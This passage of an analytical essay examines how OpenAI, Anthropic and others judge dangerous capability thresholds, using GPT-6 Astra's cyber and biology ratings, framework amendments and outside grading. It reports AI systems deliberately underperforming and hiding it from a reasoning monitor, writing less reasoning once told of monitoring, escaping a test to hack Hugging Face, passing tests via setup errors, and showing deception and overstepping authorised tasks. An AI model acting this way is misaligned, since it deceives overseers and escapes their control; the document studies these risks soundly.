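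Counting refusals as correct answers puts an upper limit on the error they cause, but nobody can set a similar limit on the error from leaving prompts untried or stopping too soon. In one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, so testers who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, had to restart an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, when it gave up or asked for hints against its instructions. Testers might also fail to detect a model that deliberately underperformed.

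### Leaked answers and worn-out tests

A score can also be too high. If a model's training data included the test questions, or something close to them, its score partly reflects memory, a problem called contamination. When OpenAI removed more of the contamination from one biology test, o3's score fell below the 43 percent the company had already published.

The clearest recent case is ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known security flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. It measures how far a model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. Astra scored 100 percent, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. OpenAI suspects that exposure to old flaws inflated this result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded with a different one it recalled.

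To check whether Astra was relying on memory, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Memory can't explain these results. But with only 20 flaws, the margin of error for a model that succeeds on half of them is about 22 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to detect a large jump between models, but not to show whether a model has crossed a numeric limit.

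Mistakes in a test can also help a model pass. In two of OpenAI's simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex first reached its goal through errors in the setup. After OpenAI corrected the errors, the model passed one scenario properly and failed the other.

Tests also become saturated, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right. A saturated test still shows that these models have passed an old limit, but not how far beyond it they are or whether they have reached the next one. In February 2026, OpenAI was using a set of hacking challenges and a public benchmark called CVE-Bench to help decide whether a model was High in cybersecurity. By September it had retired both as saturated.

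GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 percent on CVE-Bench and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87 percent, which left the benchmark little room to separate models. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102. OpenAI used CVE-Bench to test whether a model could attack consistently, and it had judged GPT-5.2-Codex not consistent enough for the High capability threshold. The difference between passing and failing may have been about three attempts.

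New tests soon become too easy as well. With Astra's system card, OpenAI introduced SRE-Bench, a test of analysing software without its source code, and Astra solved 99.2 percent of it within four attempts. On Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks, GPT-5.3-Codex solved no challenges in February, and Astra solved nine out of ten in September. A company whose policy set a threshold score on either test would soon have needed a new threshold.

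### The evidence that Astra is Critical

The closer a test is to the real capability, the more its result proves. If the test is the dangerous act itself, performed safely, one success is strong evidence that the model has the capability. Staff can run such a test in cybersecurity by letting a model attack their own copy of a real browser, but biology has no full equivalent.

OpenAI's Critical threshold covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. For its most direct test, OpenAI had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. OpenAI's security experts supervised but could not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra broke through the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the official release's defences, so they told Astra to attack that release, and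 it succeeded after another 12 hours. It gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours. Astra used previously unknown flaws in both targets.

Other tests showed a large improvement over the previous model.

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on real software and hardware (Irregular) | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| The seven hardest of these | 0 | 0 |
| Long, multi-stage attacks (Irregular) | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
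| Software resembling OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Analysing software without its source code, four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |

Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, while OpenAI's experts reported two on targets they described as hardened. The two groups used different targets and conditions, so both can be right. The threshold also requires success against "many" systems, and OpenAI doesn't define how many. Reaching a Critical finding from two demonstrations and a set of benchmarks therefore required some judgement.

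In early August, OpenAI had found only that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. After more tests, it concluded that the model does, which required stronger safeguards during development and before release. This conclusion took a small inference from the test results compared with those in biology. The browser and operating system tests support it far better than the perfect score on ExploitBench does. If Astra had failed those tests, OpenAI would have learned much less, because the model might have succeeded with another day or a different target.

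### How much doubt a company can accept

If tests can seldom show that a model is below a line, a company needs to decide how much doubt to accept. That depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Let p be the probability that a model has the dangerous capability. F is the cost of a false alarm, which means adding safeguards that the model didn't need. M is the cost of a miss, the harm that those safeguards would have prevented. A company that adds the safeguards expects to lose (1 − p) × F through error, and one that leaves them out expects to lose p × M. It should add them when

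p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/51, or about 2 percent.

Suppose the committee assessing Heron, the invented biology model, applies this rule, starting from a 20 percent chance that Heron has the capability. Its test catches 90 percent of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 80 percent of harmless ones (its specificity). Of 1,000 models like Heron, 200 would be dangerous and 800 harmless. The test would clear 20 of the dangerous models and 640 of the harmless ones, so 20 of the 660 cleared models, or about 3 percent, would be dangerous.

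This is above the cut-off, so Heron needs the safeguards even if the test is negative. A positive result would raise the probability to 53 percent and lead to the same decision. The committee therefore doesn't need to run the test unless it wants the result for another purpose.

If the test caught at least 94 percent of dangerous models, a negative result would be enough to clear Heron. A negative result on the existing test would also be enough if a miss were less than 32 times as bad as a false alarm. A second negative result, from an equally accurate test, would lower the probability that Heron is dangerous to 0.4 percent if the two tests' errors were independent. They probably aren't, because if poor elicitation hides an ability from one set of questions, it will probably hide it from the next.

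The same arithmetic applies to uplift studies that find no effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. Someone who had put the probability of such an effect at 20 percent, and who assumed a 5 percent false alarm rate, should still put it at 14 percent after the negative result. The pooled estimate is stronger evidence against very large effects because it also uses results from the other tasks.

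The cut-off differs between safeguards because F does. In a deliberately difficult test of the monitor for ChatGPT agent, about 35 percent of the content it flagged was biology that it should have let through. Such mistakes affect scientists and students. Stopping a training run costs a company far more than wrongly filtering content. If a miss would be only four times as bad as an unnecessary halt, the cut-off rises to 20 percent, so the same evidence can justify a filter but not a pause.

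### Treating a model as above the line without proof

Several companies now act as if they had a low cut-off, although they don't publish one. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, even though it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

The scores alone would not have led to that decision. ChatGPT agent did worse than the median expert on questions about published protocols and no better than earlier models on virology questions. But it answered four of ten very hard questions that required a thorough literature search, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside specialists who each spent three to five hours with an unrestricted version thought it could help trained people substantially. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

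OpenAI was cautious because its previous models had already been close to the threshold, and improvements that each looked minor could together push a model over it. A company that compares each model only with the last one may never see a significant change, even as its models cross the threshold. OpenAI took the same precaution with GPT-5 the following month.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI used something closer to a fixed rule. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, a Bloomberg news brief, reported in December 2025 that the company was already planning as though new models could pose a High risk. The first model it treated that way was GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that past severe attacks had required three skills: finding advanced flaws, carrying out a whole attack and doing so consistently. OpenAI had a test with a threshold for each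 skill. It considered a model that failed any test probably not High, and one that passed all three only possibly High.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three. It succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated networks, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. But it failed some of the hardest scenarios and all of Irregular's multi-stage attacks. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out High. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful, calling GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026).

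The rule for GPT-5.3-Codex is easier to check than the judgement about ChatGPT agent, because a reader can see which condition changed. But the rule is also more fragile, because a model could have avoided the High label if poor elicitation had made it fail one of the three tests. The specialists who examined ChatGPT agent could notice abilities that its scores did not reflect.

A precautionary finding is supposed to hold until better evidence arrives, but in biology that evidence has not come. In September 2026, 14 months after releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI still described Astra's High rating in biology as precautionary and said that laboratory studies might change it. If no test can clear a leading model, the threshold no longer distinguishes between leading models and becomes a minimum standard for all of them. That is sensible while the required safeguards are filters and account checks,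 but it would be much harder to justify if they included a halt to development.

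## Do the rules hold when they become costly?

In August 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether to halt development of its best model, GPT-6 Astra. Its tests suggested that the model had triggered a rule in the company's framework that could stop this work.

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, requires the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified the safeguards such a model needs. OpenAI had expected to specify them in an update before any model reached that level. It also promised to review the document at least once a year.

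### From the first warning to the release

In July, OpenAI models other than Astra broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and four other services (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it secured its research systems.

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from new tests that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical.

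| Date | What OpenAI had found | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Astra might be Critical | Paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls |
| 18 August | The same | Disclosed the two-week pause, kept its largest planned training run on hold and said it would revise the framework |
| 28 August | No new announcement | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical | Judged the safeguards sufficient for release, while holding back some smaller experimental runs |
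| 3 September | The same | Released Astra |

The runs were for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI was preparing the large run for future versions of Astra.

These measures took time and computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work it covers. It also describes a rule for the most serious alerts, under which staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 18 August, OpenAI had yet to move many projects to more secure systems. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release was a few weeks late, partly because of the pause after the Hugging Face attack and partly because OpenAI took extra time to make the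 launch safe.

The two-week pause is weak evidence that the framework works, because an attack like the one on Hugging Face would have given any company reason to secure its systems. The framework deserves more credit for the slowdown after 6 August. OpenAI said it was slowing Astra's release because it could not rule out the Critical threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

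### The missing standard

OpenAI does not appear to have published a standard for Critical models before it released Astra. Its 1 September announcement of the Critical finding still linked to the April 2025 version of its framework. The system card released with Astra contains no separate standard for Critical models, and OpenAI was still preparing a new framework at the end of September.

The closest substitute is a passage in the 1 September announcement that sets two goals but gives no test or pass mark for either. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own.

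OpenAI applied stricter controls to Astra than its framework lists for High models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored its full reasoning and actions, and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. But readers can't infer from this description which controls the next model will need.

A published standard might also have been vague. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls even the High standard "super vague". But readers could still have compared a published standard with the several awkward results in the system card.

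OpenAI's protections rely partly on monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes there. In one test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy target. A monitor that saw only the reasoning caught every successful attack when nobody had mentioned monitoring to Astra. It caught substantially fewer when OpenAI told Astra that such a monitor was in use, even without asking Astra to evade it. Some successful attacks contained no written reasoning.

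A monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught all of these attacks, and the monitors OpenAI uses in practice do see actions, so OpenAI may have been right to consider its safeguards sufficient. But the UK AI Security Institute had limited time with the model and could not finish testing how well monitoring works on long tasks. Without a Critical standard, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's own rules should have allowed a release while that question was open.

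### Did OpenAI keep its rule?

OpenAI can make a reasonable case that it did. The framework requires it to specify standards but does not mention publishing them, so it could do this internally. Until 1 September, OpenAI had only found that Astra might be Critical. By the time it confirmed the finding, it had set new requirements for training, and it judged that the safeguards for release were sufficient. In the meantime, it had paused any work on Astra that did not meet the new controls.

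That arrangement serves the rule's purpose, which is to prevent a company from developing a dangerous model without adequate protection. A complete halt might even have worked against that purpose, because it would have ruled out the smaller training runs that OpenAI used in August to check its safeguards and gather evidence about the model's behaviour.

The case against OpenAI starts with the words "halt further development". OpenAI never completely stopped work on Astra. It continued smaller-scale training while it was still deciding on the controls, and on 18 August it had only "started implementing" the stronger security requirements. Forlini read the framework as committing OpenAI to pause development of a Critical model while it worked out further protections.

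OpenAI's defence also depends on when Astra counted as Critical. The company had treated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule that level out. If it had applied the same standard to Critical, the halt would have begun on 7 August. The framework doesn't specify how much doubt is enough to trigger a level, so OpenAI could require firmer evidence for a halt than it had for extra filters. It also restarted the large run, which was meant to produce Astra's successors, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical.

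On balance, OpenAI followed the purpose of its rule more closely than its wording. It slowed down, spent heavily on protections and released the model only after testing them. But someone who read the framework in 2025 would have expected OpenAI to stop work on such a model and to publish the standard before resuming.

OpenAI had also said it expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model, but it didn't. It had not promised to do so, but it had nearly 16 months between publishing version 2 and the first warning about Astra. The update would have been the public's best chance to learn what a Critical model would require.

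The rule was weaker than it looked. The halt would last only until the company specified a standard, so the company could end it by writing a document. OpenAI's 2023 framework had tied further development to a model's rating after protections, so the restriction would have lasted until new tests gave a lower rating. Those tests had flaws, but OpenAI could not have met that condition just by writing a document.

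### Amendments made just before a rule applies

OpenAI left its rule unchanged until a model reached it. A year earlier, Anthropic had amended its ASL-3 security standard shortly before applying it to a model. It made the amendment on 14 May 2025 and applied ASL-3 for the first time eight days later, to Claude Opus 4.

The amendment narrowed the kinds of insider theft that ASL-3 had to protect against. The earlier text had already excluded theft by employees working for a hostile state. The new text also excluded theft by sophisticated insiders, including people with lasting access to the systems that process the model's weights. Anthropic said ASL-3 should still stop most insiders, and that it would strengthen these protections further as it prepared for ASL-4.

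This limit is defensible because engineers who work with the weights every day are hard to guard against without slowing the whole company. But they were just as hard to guard against when Anthropic wrote the earlier version. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have passed under the old wording. If not, it might have had to add controls or delay Opus 4.

Other amendments raise the same suspicion, with less evidence. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI applied its new criteria and also argued that many of the problems needed societal solutions. Under the 2023 framework, a "high" rating for persuasion would have blocked a release, but nothing OpenAI has published shows that a model was about to receive that rating.

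Anthropic narrowed its threshold for automated research on 8 July 2026. In its August report, which assessed the company's models as of a week later, it concluded that they had not crossed the threshold. In November it declared that it had met the threshold, so the narrower wording may have delayed the finding but did not prevent it.

The timing of an amendment alone can't show that a company acted in bad faith. A company learns most about a rule when it first has to apply it, so honest corrections tend to come at the same time as convenient ones. The direction of the changes is more informative, because a company that was only correcting mistakes should sometimes make its rules harder to meet, even in late amendments. OpenAI's August measures did tighten its practice, but it introduced them without amending its framework.

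A company could remove much of the doubt by assessing its next model under both the old and the new wording and publishing both results. Anthropic could have reported that Opus 4 met the new security standard and stated whether it also met the old one. This would take little extra work, because staff have to do most of the assessment anyway. Current laws require less. Under California's 30-day rule, a company may already have released the model by the time it explains the change.

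### Clauses about less careful competitors

A company can also relax its safeguards without amending anything, if its framework lets it respond to competitors. Under version 2, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must then meet three conditions:

1. The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
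2. OpenAI publicly acknowledges that it is making the change.
3. OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this.

OpenAI included the third condition to avoid a race to the bottom, but that condition does little by itself. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99 of every 100 dangerous requests and a rival's stop 50. OpenAI could weaken its filters until they stopped 51 and still be more protective than the rival, even though 49 of every 100 dangerous requests would then get through instead of 1.

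The condition about overall risk therefore has to prevent this, and it depends on the word "meaningfully". OpenAI could argue that attackers already have the rival's model, so a second poorly protected model adds little risk. That argument becomes more convincing as the rival's model becomes more dangerous. If several companies reason this way, each can describe its own contribution as small while the total risk grows.

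The requirement to acknowledge the change is more useful, because it lets the public see that competition has weakened a safeguard. But competitors can also influence OpenAI's decisions without triggering this requirement. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what is publicly known about other companies' safeguards, so it could accept weaker protection without OpenAI invoking the clause. OpenAI's public case for releasing Astra rests on the quality of the safeguards, and the company has not announced any adjustment because of a rival.

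By contrast, Anthropic's current policy says the company may go ahead without the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry, except in two situations described in an appendix. Broadly, it must delay if it has a significant lead over its competitors, or if the other leading developers have adequate protections. In either situation, waiting would not put a less careful company ahead.

The difference matters most when a company knows little about its rivals, which is usually the case because companies keep some of their strongest models private. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards if it can't confirm that a rival has been careless, whereas Anthropic can continue if it can't tell whether it is ahead or whether its rivals are well protected. OpenAI's clause is therefore stricter under uncertainty, provided that OpenAI takes "rigorously confirm" seriously.

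Anthropic's approach also has a coordination problem. If two equally advanced companies each promised to adopt expensive protections only if the other had them, they would keep their promises whether both adopted the protections or neither did. Each would need a way to check the other's protections, or someone to require both to act at the same time.

OpenAI slowed down without any assurance that its rivals would do the same. On 14 August, a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its new risk report, according to Axios. The companies were assessing different models and different risks, so the statement doesn't show that Anthropic was less careful. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that developers needed tools for coordinating the pace of work "across labs and across countries".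 In a policy statement, OpenAI has since promised to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

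No published threshold appears to have required this decision. The Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for what a model can do, and misalignment is not one of its tracked categories. OpenAI does consider misalignment when it assesses safeguards. A model rated High or Critical in any category needs a report on the risk that it will cause severe harm acting on its own. GPT-6.1 Astra presumably needed one because its predecessor was rated Critical.

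The reported test results would have made it harder for OpenAI to argue in that report that the model has good values or reliably follows instructions. But the framework also accepts arguments based on monitoring or restricted access, so OpenAI could have released a more deceptive model if it had trusted its monitoring.

OpenAI probably applied a newer internal standard. In August, it began requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and on 1 September it said it had raised its alignment thresholds, without publishing them. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it wrote that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

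In this case an unpublished rule seems to have stopped a launch, which suggests that published rules aren't the only ones that restrain companies. But the case also makes it harder to argue that the public should trust internal judgement. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and because the thresholds are unpublished, outsiders can't check whether it met the standard its predecessor had missed.

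OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold GPT-6.1 Astra back. Customers don't want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and another incident like the one at Hugging Face would have been very damaging. The company may also have cared about safety, but the decision doesn't show what it would do if a dangerous model were also an excellent product.

### Why a short delay is weak evidence

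Astra comes closer to that test, because customers wanted it and OpenAI delayed it anyway. But the release came only 27 days after the first warning, and a company that would abandon its rules under heavy pressure might still accept a delay of a few weeks.

Such a delay can be weak evidence that a company would keep to its rules at great cost, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company would keep to a rule even at great cost. Suppose also that a company of this kind would delay a model like Astra for a month 90 percent of the time. A company that would abandon the rule if the cost became high would still delay the model 70 percent of the time, because it can afford a month's delay and would get good publicity. After seeing the delay, the observer should raise the estimate from 50 to about 56 percent (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7)).

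A delay of a year would be much stronger evidence. If the committed company would accept one 60 percent of the time and the uncommitted one only 5 percent, the estimated probability that a company is committed would rise to about 92 percent. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has held back a leading model for that long under one of these rules while a rival moved ahead.

The public cases are also an incomplete sample. A company that delays a launch for safety has good reason to announce it. If a committee decides that a model is just below a threshold and needs no safeguards, the launch may look like any other. The cases from 2025 and 2026 are evidence that frameworks are more than publicity, because companies built expensive protections and postponed or cancelled releases. But we can't tell from these cases how often a company avoided a demanding rule by deciding that it did not apply.

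## What does a risk category say without the rule behind it?

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI reached each label by applying a rule to evidence. If a company gives its next model a higher label, readers can't tell from the label alone whether the model is more dangerous or the company changed its tests, its thresholds or the way it combines them.

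For example, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology partly out of caution, although the agent did no better than earlier models on virology questions.

OpenAI's framework attaches certain safeguards to the label "High", so a reader can learn from the label alone what the company has promised to do. The reader also needs the rule behind the label to learn how dangerous the model is.

### Four biology tests and nine possible answers

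OpenAI compares a model's results on its four High-level biology tests with limits based on human expert performance. Astra's raw scores are above the limits for virology questions and TroubleshootingBench, which covers errors in unpublished protocols. They are below the limits for ProtocolQA, which covers errors in published protocols, and for tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that specialists rarely write down.

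If every refusal counts as a correct answer, the tacit knowledge result passes its limit too. OpenAI thinks the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench may be saturated, and is considering retiring both.

This table shows the label that each of three simple rules would produce. Leaving out the two possibly saturated tests has the same effect with either set of scores.

| Astra is High if it exceeds | Raw scores (2 of 4 above the limit) | Refusals counted as correct (3 of 4) | Without the two possibly saturated tests (1 of 2) |
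|---|---|---|---|
| Any limit | High | High | High |
| More than half of the limits | Not High | High | Not High |
| All the limits | Not High | Not High | Not High |

OpenAI writes that three of the four results are above their limits, so it is treating Astra as High as a precaution. This part of the system card gives no rule for combining the tests, so a reader can't tell whether two results would have been enough. The exact wording of a rule could matter, because with the raw scores Astra would be High under "at least half" but not under "more than half".

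Readers can infer little about the rule from the published scores. Even if exceeding an additional limit can never remove a model's High label, there are 168 possible rules for assigning the label based on which of four limits a model exceeds, including one that always assigns it and one that never does. Astra's adjusted results and its High label are consistent with 148 of them.

The treatment of refusals is easier to check. On the tacit knowledge test, Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused about 16. OpenAI's most cautious assumption counts all 16 as correct, which is generous to the model. SecureBio, which also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. By that method, Astra got 38 of 44 right, or 86 percent, which is still above the limit of 80. The other three results are unchanged, so OpenAI's count of three doesn't depend on counting refusals as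 correct.

The adjustment can also mislead because a model that refuses more questions gets a higher adjusted score. OpenAI attributes some very large jumps in Astra's reported scores mostly to safety training rather than new abilities. A model that refused every question would score 100 percent on all four tests and be rated High under every rule in the table, even if it could not answer any biology questions correctly.

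### How the rule changes the meaning of "High"

Suppose one model in five is dangerous, and the company behind Heron, the invented biology model, has four tests. Each test flags 80 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of harmless ones, and the tests' errors are independent.

| A model is High if it exceeds | Chance that a High model is dangerous | Chance that a model below High is dangerous |
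|---|---|---|
| Any limit | 42% | 0.06% |
| More than half of the limits | 98% | 4% |
| All the limits | 99.9% | 13% |

Under the "any" rule, most models labeled High are harmless, but a model without the label is almost certainly safe. Under the "all" rule, a model labeled High is almost certainly dangerous, but about one in eight of the models the company clears is dangerous too. Real tests tend to be wrong about the same models, which would bring the three rows closer together, but the label would still mean different things under different rules.

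A company that follows a rule-out standard needs a rule close to "any", since one worrying result can stop it from showing that a model is below the threshold. OpenAI's precautionary rating of Astra in biology fits this. But in February 2026, OpenAI used a rule close to "all" for High in cybersecurity, where it considered a model that failed any of three tests probably not High. Under that rule, Astra would not have been High in biology.

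The difference makes sense because the cybersecurity tests cover skills that an attacker needs in combination, while the four biology tests cover overlapping kinds of laboratory knowledge. But a customer or official who sees "High" in both categories could easily assume that OpenAI reached the two ratings in the same way.

### Astra's other two labels

The Critical rating in cybersecurity is the easiest of the three to follow, because Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating system come close to the ability that OpenAI's definition describes. A reader who disputes the rating can argue about whether those attacks meet the definition.

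The finding on self-improvement is much harder to reconstruct. The High threshold is the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant. To test this directly, OpenAI would have to measure how much faster its research goes with Astra, then estimate how much faster it would go with all those extra engineers. In the system card, it reports tests of five narrower skills:

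- finding the causes of 41 real problems in OpenAI's research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days
- writing fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware
- speeding up the training of a small language model on a single chip
- improving an existing open model within five hours
- solving 72 data science problems, most of them from competitions

Astra scored 78.05 percent on the first test, or 32 of the 41 problems. OpenAI describes this as below its indicative threshold for High, but the text doesn't give the threshold. Astra fell short by one problem if the threshold is 80 percent, and by seven if it is 95 percent. The margin of error for a test of this size is about 13 percentage points either way, so the score would be weak evidence that Astra is below High in the first case and fairly good evidence in the second.

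OpenAI doesn't compare the other four results with any limit in the text. It writes that Astra performed strongly on low-level code and did better than its predecessor at training the small model, but that success with a small model doesn't show that Astra could design and carry out a full-scale training run. That is a sensible reason for caution about the result, but a reader can't tell from it what combination of results would have put Astra in the High category.

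OpenAI may well be right that Astra is below High. The definition compares the model with a mid-career engineer, so such an engineer's score on the same 41 problems would make the finding much easier to judge.

A High rating would have changed little for Astra, because its cybersecurity rating already requires strong security. But outsiders also use these findings to judge how close companies are to automating their research, and the labels alone can't show which company has automated more of its work. Anthropic declared in November that it had met its research threshold, but that threshold concerns the speed of AI progress, while OpenAI's concerns the help its researchers get from a model.

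### When a company changes the rule

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* documents several changes of this kind. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework described one level for AI research as a substantial acceleration of progress, such as a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate. Version 3.0 refers only to a substantial acceleration compared with historical rates. A model that doubled the pace of research would clearly have met the old description, but under the new one someone has to decide whether a doubling is "substantial". In the same revision, the company replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", so readers can no longer tell who would decide.

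xAI's case is more troubling. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the company removed them from the final version in August 2025. According to SaferAI, Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. Someone who read only the final framework would not know that these thresholds had existed.

Changing the tests can also accidentally change a label, even when the model's abilities stay the same. If OpenAI retires the two biology tests that may be saturated, a new model with Astra's scores would exceed one of the two remaining limits. Under a "more than half" rule, it would drop below High. One way to prevent this is to report one model's results on the old and new tests side by side, as OpenAI did for Astra when it replaced two of its tests for Critical biology.

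SaferAI wants companies to publish a record of each change and the reason for it. Without one, outsiders can't easily tell a correction from a weaker commitment. SaferAI cites the third version of Anthropic's policy as evidence that companies can do this, since Anthropic explained at length why it was dropping its promise to pause.

### What graders found

SaferAI also measured how fully companies write down their rules. It scored each of its 65 criteria from 0 to 100 percent, giving a phrase such as "may consider" less credit than a firm promise. It weighted four areas equally: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. Two researchers set the initial scores and two others checked them.

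The totals ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with OpenAI just behind at 33. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54. The results on thresholds were among the weakest:

- Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less for numeric capability thresholds.
- None scored more than 10 percent for numeric limits on how well safeguards against misuse must work.
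- None defined acceptable risk by combining the probability of harm with its severity.
- None showed in advance that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk acceptable once a model had crossed a threshold.

Ten of the twelve scored at least 50 percent on their procedures for approving or stopping a project. Readers can therefore often learn how a company will decide, but seldom which measurable result would change the decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* similarly notes that companies lack clear methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable and for linking capabilities to that level of risk.

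These scores call for some caution because SaferAI compares young companies with industries, such as nuclear power, that have had decades of practice. It also gives credit for having a threshold, whether or not the threshold is a good one, so a company could raise its score with a number as arbitrary as xAI's old limit on dishonesty. xAI's score for safeguards seems harsh, since the company had promised to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, although SaferAI may have counted that limit under another criterion. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

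The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a newer grading that covers nine companies. Seven experts graded several aspects of the companies' work, including their safety frameworks, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Grade for its safety framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| Meta | C- |
| xAI | D |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | D- |
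| DeepSeek, Mistral | F |

The recommendations for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta include making their thresholds measurable, and those for Anthropic include replacing verbal thresholds with numbers. The Institute found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision. This finding applies to xAI's older framework, which the company replaced four weeks after the Institute stopped collecting evidence.

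Grades like these also depend on the grader's rule. SaferAI scored Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Readers can trace SaferAI's result because it published its reasons for all 780 scores. Meta, for instance, gained from describing detailed threat scenarios. The Future of Life Institute published its evidence, but its experts chose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't work out why Anthropic got a B- rather than a C+.

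### Reasons to keep the rule private

Companies have several reasons to withhold some of the information behind a risk label. A test question about making a pathogen could help someone make one, especially if the answer is included. OpenAI's framework allows the company to redact or summarise what it publishes to protect safety or intellectual property, as Samadi notes in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (2026). But a rule such as "three limits out of four" contains no biological information, and neither do the limits themselves, which OpenAI already publishes for its biology tests.

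Publishing a company's rule wouldn't help the people best placed to game it, its own staff, because they already know it. But it could help a future model, because text about the rule could end up in its training data, and the model might learn which score leads to restrictions and aim below it. Astra hid every deliberate failure from a monitor that read its reasoning when it was told to fail a set of programming tasks without being detected, and OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably. This risk is a good reason to publish exact limits only after testing a model, and to change the tests before the next one.

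Trade secrets matter most in self-improvement evaluations. OpenAI's debugging test comes from its own experiments, so a full description could show competitors what the company is working on. Elicitation methods can also be commercially valuable. Publishing the limit for a test would reveal much less, especially when the score is already public.

Precise rules also create legal risk, since California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. SaferAI acknowledges this risk but replies that frameworks are supposed to hold developers accountable in this way.

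A company that says it has no rule to publish, because its committee weighs all the evidence, is harder to answer. A committee may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole, as the Claude Opus 4 decision showed. But its members should be able to name results that would have changed their minds. If they can't, they would have reached the same finding whatever the tests showed, and there was little point in running the tests.

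### Reporting standards and rules registered in advance

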